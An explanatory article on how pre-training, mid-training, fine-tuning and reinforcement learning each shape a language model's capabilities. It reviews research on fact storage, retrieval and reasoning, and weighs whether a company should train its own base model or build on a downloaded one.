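# Pre-training data and the source of a language model's capabilities: training a new model versus post-training an existing one

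## How a model is trained, and three versions of the claim

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that its developers set by training. They feed text through the model, measure how poorly it predicted what came next, and adjust each parameter slightly to improve the prediction. The first stage of training, usually the largest, is pre-training on trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills.

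A company that wants its own model can pre-train one from scratch on data it chooses, or further train a model that another developer has pre-trained. Further training is usually far cheaper. The argument for pre-training anyway is that a model's abilities come from its pre-training data, and later training only brings out abilities the model already has. If so, a company that builds on someone else's model cannot end up with anything very different from what its rivals can build on the same model.

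### From raw text to assistant

Most developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of a model family's development.

Pre-training for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else when asked. In an example from an introduction on O'Reilly Radar, a user who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, why people like golden retrievers might get back the same question about labradors and poodles, because on many web pages one question follows another.

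Developers track pre-training with a single number, the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the true next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the probability the model gave to each true token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(true token | the tokens before it)

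Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.40 and "chocolate" 0.10. The loss is then (3.00 + 0.92 + 2.30) / 3 = 2.07. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 8, roughly equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Real values can be much lower. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 more recently. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40 per cent. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining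 loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), and code is easier to predict than most prose.

Loss is an average over one body of text, so two models with the same loss may still have learned different things. Loss also describes only the base model, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens that combined the best pre-training text with maths and code problems, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and worked reasoning. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, prepared the model for longer inputs. The result is still a base model, but it is better suited to the training that follows. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training", on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.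 *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses less data than pre-training and more than fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to answer prompts, using example prompts paired with desired responses written by people or other models. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually score only the model's predictions of the response tokens. At this stage, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from examples with long written-out chains of thought. Its developers then added preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

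Reinforcement learning uses tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them, rather than desired answers to copy. The scorer can be a checker for a maths result, a test suite for code, or another model that grades the attempts. The model makes several attempts at a task, the scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The aim is to maximise the expected score, and the trained model succeeds more often at tasks of that kind. If every attempt at a task fails, training has no success to reinforce, so the result depends a good deal on what the starting model can already do.

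Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can be used at several of these points. In the simplest case, a strong "teacher" model writes answers and the developer uses them as fine-tuning examples for a "student". In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe that Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash and that was also used for DeepSeek V4. The developer trains a separate specialist teacher for each domain, then distils them all into one final model. Distillation complicates any claim about pre-training data, because a student can learn from its teacher some of what the teacher learned from data the student's developer never had.

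The stages of training have begun to overlap. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pre-training at the developer Arcee AI, cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pre-training mix includes the kind of conversations once reserved for fine-tuning. Web text made up roughly 85 per cent of GPT-3's training mixture and, by Singh's count, 15 per cent of MAI-Thinking-1's, although the two mixtures are categorised differently. Singh prefers to classify training by how the model learns, either by predicting supplied text or by improving through scored attempts, rather than by the stage a dataset belongs to. The order of the stages is also open to question. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports experiments on puzzles that began from shared pre-training. Mixing mid-training data into the reinforcement learning updates gave higher accuracy than separate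 stages at small and large compute budgets, and separate stages were competitive only at some budgets in between.

### What each stage costs

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

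Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or 1,000 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the ratio that makes the best use of training compute at roughly 20, and current practice at hundreds to thousands, because developers accept a longer training run to get a model that is cheaper to use. The developer then fine-tunes this model on one million examples of 2,000 tokens each.

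| | Tokens | Operations | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | about $1.0–2.2 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about $190–450 |

Fine-tuning takes 5,000 times less computation. The dollar figures use a formula from the research group Epoch AI. It divides the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves, here 15 to 35 per cent of its peak, and multiplies the resulting hours by the rental price. Ettinger and colleagues assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which is also used here. The figures exclude salaries, data, experiments and failed runs.

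Comparisons like this one led to the idea that post-training is small. That no longer holds in general, because reinforcement learning uses compute differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides that compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring, so a count of training tokens leaves out much of it. The attempts can be very long: Lambert cites figures from Microsoft AI in which the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns. Chips also run less efficiently here than in pre-training, at 5 to 20 per cent of peak on Epoch AI's assumptions.

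Even a non-profit laboratory now uses a lot of compute for post-training. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers let one reinforcement learning run continue for another 21 days on 224 chips. The extension used more than a tenth as many chip-days as the model's main pre-training run. The ratio is higher among commercial developers. Singh reports that Xiaomi divides the compute for a final model about equally between pre-training and post-training. Lambert shows estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pre-training falls from 67 per cent of all compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5 to 55 per cent. These are shares of all the compute the two companies use, so they do not give the split for any one model. Because the total has grown enormously, the falling share does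 not mean that pre-training has shrunk in absolute terms.

The gains from post-training have also been large. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, except for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI changed tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make their losses harder to compare. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a similar pattern. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that reasoning models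 with equally good bases still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole.

But pre-training still matters. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

### What a downloaded model leaves open

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change all its parameters. They can fine-tune it on their own examples, run reinforcement learning on their own tasks, or resume next-token training on their own documents (continued pre-training). But the original developer has already made several decisions.

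The data mixture is the most important thing a new owner inherits. The owner did not choose the proportions of data the model was trained on and usually cannot look them up. Further training adds to what the model learned from that data without replacing it. Developers of "fully open" models such as Olmo, Marin and Apertus do release their data, and a company can start from one of Olmo's intermediate checkpoints, before the final stages of training. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, without its base model, so anyone who builds on it also inherits Alibaba's post-training.

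The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, is hard to change because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A tokeniser that suits English prose may break another language or a chemical notation into many small fragments, which makes every document longer in tokens and more expensive to process. This is not always a reason to train a new model, since the Olmo team itself uses a tokeniser derived from one of OpenAI's. The architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the model's layers, is also mostly fixed, though engineers sometimes alter it to make a model cheaper to run. The model also has a knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends, which owners can work around with newer documents or a search tool.

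### Three claims that travel together

People who say that a distinctive model needs its own pre-training data may mean one of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The ability claim is that some abilities cannot be added after pre-training. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, because a company could continue next-token training on a downloaded model for another 10 trillion tokens, which would more or less be pre-training again. The claim is meaningful only if it is limited to realistic amounts of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To support it, an experiment has to show that performance levels off and does not improve with more post-training, which a single failed attempt at fine-tuning does not show.

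According to the cost claim, the abilities can be added later, but doing so takes more compute, or does more damage to other skills, than including the data from the start. How much more can differ between a legal assistant and a model of protein sequences. Whether later training is worthwhile also depends on who is paying, because a company that starts from a free base model avoids the whole cost of pre-training. For that company, later training can be quite inefficient and still be the better deal.

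The control claim is that a company may want its own base model for reasons unrelated to ability. It may have to document where its training text came from, it may fear that a supplier will change its licence or stop releasing models, or a law or customer may require it to have its own base. No benchmark result could refute this claim, and a company that pre-trains for these reasons provides no evidence that its model can do anything a fine-tuned one could not.

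Researchers' views on the ability and cost claims tend to depend on which part of the work they do. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, sorts them into those who improve architectures and objectives, clean pre-training data, post-train models, scale everything up, or change only the prompt. In Raffel's caricature, the pre-training camp believes that better data will improve any model, while the post-training camp believes it can fix any base model. Raffel doubts that the work divides this way and asks, for instance, how developers might filter pre-training data with the later stages in mind. A company that takes its base model from outside is betting that the work divides well enough for the later stages to be done separately.

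Probably the best-known position is that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the post-training of Olmo 3, set it out in early 2025 in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published on Interconnects. Lambert compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and engine all season and gets faster by improving the aerodynamics. In an example from the Allen Institute, a second round of work on a model called OLMoE raised its average post-training score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but considers this much less efficient than drawing out existing ones, and says the hard part is knowing whether a skill is new. The essay counts mid-training as post-training, which makes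 the elicitation view easier to defend in one respect but less useful in another, because mid-training can add 100 billion tokens of fresh data.

Pachocki is close to this position, and describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Singh sees reinforcement learning as a source of capability in its own right, but one that builds on component skills the base model must already have.

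Under the elicitation view, what a company should do depends on the models available to it. If a model it can download already has the abilities it wants in latent form, the view strongly favours post-training. The view favours a new pre-training run only where the available models lack what those abilities are built from. For most commercial purposes, nobody outside the original developer can check this by reading the training data.

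## Facts: what pre-training stores and what fine-tuning fails to add

Facts are the simplest way to test what each stage of training contributes, because researchers can invent them and control where they appear in the training data. This is nearly impossible with real facts. A model that correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography, or its training data may have contained the same question and answer from a quiz site. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people.

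### Memorised but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and the employer's city. They drew every attribute at random except the employer's city, which follows from the employer, so a model could not guess a person's university from their birthplace. The biographies were six sentences long and started with a line such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". In the basic version, each person had one biography, the sentences always came in the same order, and the name appeared only once, at the start.

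The researchers pre-trained a model on all the biographies, hundreds of times each, until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the same questions about the other half. Pre-training had covered everyone's biography equally often, and fine-tuning had taught the model what the questions meant.

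The model answered almost perfectly for the people in the fine-tuning data, but was right 9.7 per cent of the time for the others. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 0 per cent, and accuracy was close to that for most attributes. More than half of the correct answers were dates of birth, the one attribute that always came straight after the name. Using larger models, making up to 1,350 passes over the biographies and trying many fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

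The likely reason is that next-token prediction does not push the model to connect the employer with the name in particular. When the model reaches the employer in a biography, it has already processed the name, date of birth, birthplace, university and subject, and any of several combinations of these is enough to predict the employer. A question about the employer contains only the name, which the model has not directly linked to the employer.

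Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activations. They ran biographies through the pre-trained model and placed probes just before each attribute. The probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had stored the fact but tied it to the preceding text. In a further test, they gave the model only a person's name. The accuracy of probes at predicting attributes from the name alone closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions.

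Varying the biographies during pre-training changed the result completely. The table gives the accuracy for people whom the fine-tuning questions left out.

| Biographies used in pre-training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five per person, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
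| Five per person, different wording and order | 96.6% |

Varying the order of the facts mattered more than varying the wording. If the employer sometimes comes first, the model can then predict it only from the name, so it has to learn that connection. With five varied biographies per person, the probes could recover all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

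Two other changes helped even when the biographies did not vary. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into pre-training instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent. They also added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", who had five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about them. Accuracy for the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names, and did the same for everyone else.

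The celebrity result is encouraging for a company that starts from a downloaded model, because that model has already been trained on varied descriptions of many people and things. But when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity text with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved but it still could not answer the questions. Only text of a similar form helped, and a company's maintenance logs or claims files may not be much like anything on the web.

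This evidence shows that question-and-answer fine-tuning does not repair facts that a model has stored badly, but it does not show that facts must be present from the start of training. In these experiments, "pre-training" means next-token training on a few million tokens of biographies. A company could match that by continuing to pre-train an existing model on many rewritten versions of its own documents. The results therefore support preparing the data well more clearly than they support pre-training a new model.

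### Facts the model has never seen

Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on facts that were already in the model in some form. The best-known study of fine-tuning on new facts is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. To establish what the model knew, they collected 170 answers under varied prompts for each of a large set of questions about people, places and organisations, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

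The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the dataset but had become worse at answering questions about other facts. When every training example was unknown, overall test accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent at the early stopping point to 25.8 per cent. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

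The damage also spread to kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning a general habit of giving answers with no basis in what it had stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that suggests a more mechanical cause, in which newly taught answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. One remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer over 40 per cent of the test questions, but its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8 per cent however long the training lasted.

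This study's evidence is too narrow to prove that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge, though it is often cited as proof. It used one model and short factual questions, and it presented each new fact as a single question and answer. The biography experiments suggest that using only one wording is one of the least effective ways to teach a fact.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests how wording affects the learning of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that was taught facts one after another. Some facts were presented as one repeated statement and others through varied examples. Whether the model could still use an earlier fact depended mainly on how the later ones were taught, and teaching those with varied examples preserved it better. With repeated statements, the model ended up failing every test question about a fact in 54 cases. Yet in those cases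 the original statement typically kept 69 per cent of the extra probability that training had given it. Much as in the biographies, the model retained the wording after losing the ability to answer. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts and keep them usable, at least in a sequence of twenty, which is far fewer than a company's archive would contain.

### Which knowledge new training can build on

A company that fine-tunes a model usually wants it to do more than repeat the facts in its training examples. If the company teaches the model to classify some of its products, it hopes the model will classify the others correctly too. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), Mehri and Schütze tested which parts of a model's existing knowledge support this kind of generalization.

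They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places, presenting the pairs as emblems in an invented novel, so that Paris was paired with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra. They never mentioned continents or the rule. Finally, they tested whether the model would match Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, with the crab. It could do so only by using what it had already learned about Munich's location.

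Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how "linearly readable" each of 70 relations was in 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For the relation between a place and its continent, for example, they compressed the model's internal state at the place's name to 16 numbers and checked whether a classifier using only weighted sums of those numbers could pick the right continent.

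Linear readability strongly predicted success on the held-out cases, with a correlation across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many answers and training examples there were, and how often the subjects appear in a large public training corpus. Recall alone was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation arose because well-recalled relations also tend to be linearly readable. Replacing animals with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference.

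Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support this kind of generalisation and "inert" if the model can only recall them. The fine-tuned models' errors also fit the pattern, since their wrong labels matched one of the classifier's top three guesses more often than they matched one of the original model's top three answers.

The study is correlational, since it did not vary how readable a relation was. Allen-Zhu and Li did, by varying the biographies, and saw fine-tuning start to work. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that pre-training affects later training through how it stores facts as well as which facts it includes. This gives some support to the cost claim, since a company might need much more fine-tuning data where the relevant knowledge in its base model is inert. Anyone with the model's weights can test for this before paying for fine-tuning. It is still an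 open question whether further training can make inert knowledge active.

### How often a fact appears

Most facts on the web appear rarely, and models are much worse at recalling these. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

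Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people with access to the relevant text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the model more accurate.

Collecting more general text would not help much. Kandpal and colleagues found that five training corpora, assembled separately by different groups, covered the same facts to very similar degrees, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A company that pre-trains on its own crawl of the public web should therefore expect its model to have roughly the same gaps as other models, unless it adds text that the other corpora lack.

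Newer models are far better at recall, but the pattern remains. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Their formula for 16 of the models is:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters.

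The two coefficients imply that giving a model ten times as many parameters helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic (10 to the power of 1.48/0.46). If a company pre-trains a small model on extra specialist text, that model could therefore easily recall less about the specialism than a much larger model the company could have downloaded. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because the data are observational and cover only references, and because S counts works on a topic, which add new facts as well as repeating old ones. The lead author also co-founded the service that graded the references, although the other authors checked its accuracy against human ratings.

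A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to continue. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking it four questions, two of them reversed so that the original answer became the subject.

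By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent from the most visited pages but only 63.3 per cent from the least visited. When the strongest reasoning models could write out their thinking before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

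The recall test is strict because a model has to get all four questions right, which widens the gap between storage and recall. Wikipedia is also a favourable case because developers almost always train on it. Even so, the results are good evidence for the elicitation view of public facts. A large base model probably contains most public facts already, and post-training and reasoning can make more of them available. A company's private records are different because no outside developer's pre-training data contains them.

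### Supplying facts at run time

A model does not always need to store facts, because they can be supplied in the prompt. Retrieval systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, and many models now accept prompts long enough to hold whole reports. Supplying facts this way is usually much cheaper than training, and a company can update a document without retraining the model.

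Retrieval works very well for looking up facts. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, access to a large store of public text and tested it on four benchmarks.

| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1.5% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.6% | 77.7% |
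| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6% | 34.8% |

The system's gain on SimpleQA is very large, but its gain on GPQA, where finding a relevant passage is only a small part of the work, is about four points. A company whose product mainly looks things up therefore has little reason to train facts into a model. Search alone will probably not be enough for a product that needs expert judgement in a difficult field.

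Retrieval helps even when the model has already trained on the documents. Fang and colleagues pre-trained their own models and then let them search the same data. On MMLU, this improved results as much as using about five times the pre-training compute on average, though only 2.9 times for the largest model. Pre-training evidently leaves much of the information in its data unused, so a company that trains a model on its own documents should probably keep them searchable too.

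*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far retrieval can replace pre-training in models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Retrieval was a poor substitute in models trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter. Above that level, each token in the searchable store could replace several tokens of pre-training. Current open-weight models are trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, well above this threshold.

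But Singh and colleagues measured that exchange rate by the probability the model gave to the right answer. When they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead, larger and more heavily trained models tended to gain more from retrieval. Better search queries helped mainly with knowledge-heavy questions. Retrieval therefore reduces the need to store facts, but a company still needs a capable base model to use what retrieval finds.

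Even with the right information in the prompt, a model may not use it properly. *CL-bench* (February 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge supplied in the prompt. The best model tested at its release, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of them. Later models may well do better, but the result shows that learning from a long document is a different ability from finding a fact in it.

The prompt can also conflict with what the model has stored. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests this by giving models false statements about well-known subjects, such as a new capital for Poland. The more often the subject had appeared in training data, the more likely a model was to ignore the prompt and give the memorised answer. Post-training made some model families more likely to follow the prompt and others less likely, and so did small changes in the wording of the question. This matters most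 for a company whose information, such as a revised safety limit for a common drug, contradicts what has been widely published. It would have to test each candidate model on such cases before relying on retrieval.

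## Reasoning: how the early data sets what reinforcement learning can reach

A company can supply missing facts in a prompt, but not the ability to work through a hard problem. Developers build this ability largely with reinforcement learning, which needs a starting model that sometimes solves such problems. To find out how much the result depends on pre-training, researchers vary it, keep the later stages the same and compare the finished models. Few people outside the large developers can afford to do this at commercial scale, so most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch.

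### How little exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on arithmetic problems generated by a program. Each problem was a set of quantities that depended on one another, described in a setting such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations determined the difficulty. Because all the intermediate steps were known, the researchers could require all the working to be right before counting an answer as correct.

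One experiment tested whether models could apply a skill in a setting they had rarely seen. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens, mostly problems with 2 to 20 operations in a single setting. A second setting appeared only in problems with two operations, and the number of these problems varied between models. Every model then had the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them in the second setting and some with as many as 20 operations.

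Reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pre-training data. At 1 per cent it worked, even for problems with 20 operations. The gain was as large as 60 points in pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts is correct. The models that failed probably produced almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce. They did not lack practice material, since every model had 100,000 problems in the second setting.

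This is some of the best evidence for the ability claim, because a lot of reinforcement learning did not make up for a gap in pre-training. But the gap was small and would have been easy to fill with about 100 million tokens of very simple text, which is one per cent of 10 billion. The public web probably holds that much basic material on most commercial subjects, and where it does not, a company could add the material to a downloaded model through continued pre-training. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the exposure works as well when it comes after the rest of the training data. Their models also had unusually narrow training data. A model trained on text about only one setting lacks the vocabulary of another, whereas a commercial base model's training data includes at least the vocabulary of most trades.

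In another experiment, the settings were familiar but the problems got harder. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and the researchers then ran reinforcement learning on one of four ranges of difficulty. For problems with up to 10 operations, the models' first attempts became more reliable, but pass@128 did not improve because it was already near its maximum. For longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally. It gained much less from practising on problems it had mastered or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost always failed.

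Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend selecting new practice problems as the model improves, because problems once out of reach become solvable. The base model therefore determines where reinforcement learning can start, but doesn't necessarily limit how far it can go.

The researchers also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning using equal compute. They estimated that one reinforcement learning problem takes as much compute as 5/3 × 6 attempts × 2,048 tokens, or about 20,500 tokens, of mid-training. They then varied how a fixed amount of compute was split between the two, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. For new problems of the same length, a large share of mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the most accurate first attempts. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most but not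 all of the compute for reinforcement learning worked better. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

A company can run mid-training on a model it has downloaded, so the 10.8 points support adding well-chosen text before reinforcement learning but give no particular reason to pre-train a new model.

### Predicting the result from pre-training loss

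Generated arithmetic problems are very uniform. Chess is closer to a real subject because it has a large record of human play and a computer can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each move as four tokens and trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site. They fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

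For four model sizes, the researchers started reinforcement learning from checkpoints that had pre-trained for different lengths of time, which gave 36 combinations. They summarised the results in one formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ operations. The function f gives the share of puzzles the model solves when C equals C_ref, and g gives how much that share rises with each tenfold increase in C. If g were 0.05, ten times as much reinforcement learning compute would add five percentage points.

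Pre-training affects both parts. Models with a lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly matched ranking them by final score. Loss was a weaker predictor of the models' scores before reinforcement learning. The gain per tenfold increase also rose with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and depended more on tokens than on model size.

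Over the range that Shen and colleagues studied, models with more pre-training started ahead and also improved faster during reinforcement learning, so the weaker models did not catch up. The stronger models cannot keep improving faster indefinitely, because scores level off near the maximum, but most of the runs stopped well before that point. Only the 20-million-parameter model's runs were long enough to estimate a final score, and pre-training loss predicted that score too.

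More pre-training was not always the best use of compute. For single-attempt accuracy in the 20-million-parameter model, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. The starting model was the main constraint when the budget was small, but further pre-training brought less and less improvement as the budget increased. In the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, while more pre-training often raised it. On hard puzzles, though, reinforcement learning raised the frequency of some correct moves that had been nearly absent.

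The formula comes from varying how much chess the models saw, so it is little help in choosing which data to use. The loss in the formula is also measured on chess, so a company that wants a legal or medical model cannot assume that loss on general web text would predict its results equally well.

Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on mathematics, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from a corpus of mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints. Each checkpoint then went through the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems. Again, checkpoints with a lower loss scored higher at the end, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. But all the checkpoints came from a single run, in which the loss fell as the tokens accumulated, so the experiment cannot separate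 the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

The nearest commercial equivalent is in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, trained its own model. In a side experiment, Cursor continued pre-training a 30-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on mostly code, using three levels of compute spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each version then went through the same small round of supervised fine-tuning and an identical reinforcement learning run. Versions with lower loss on code after fine-tuning had higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

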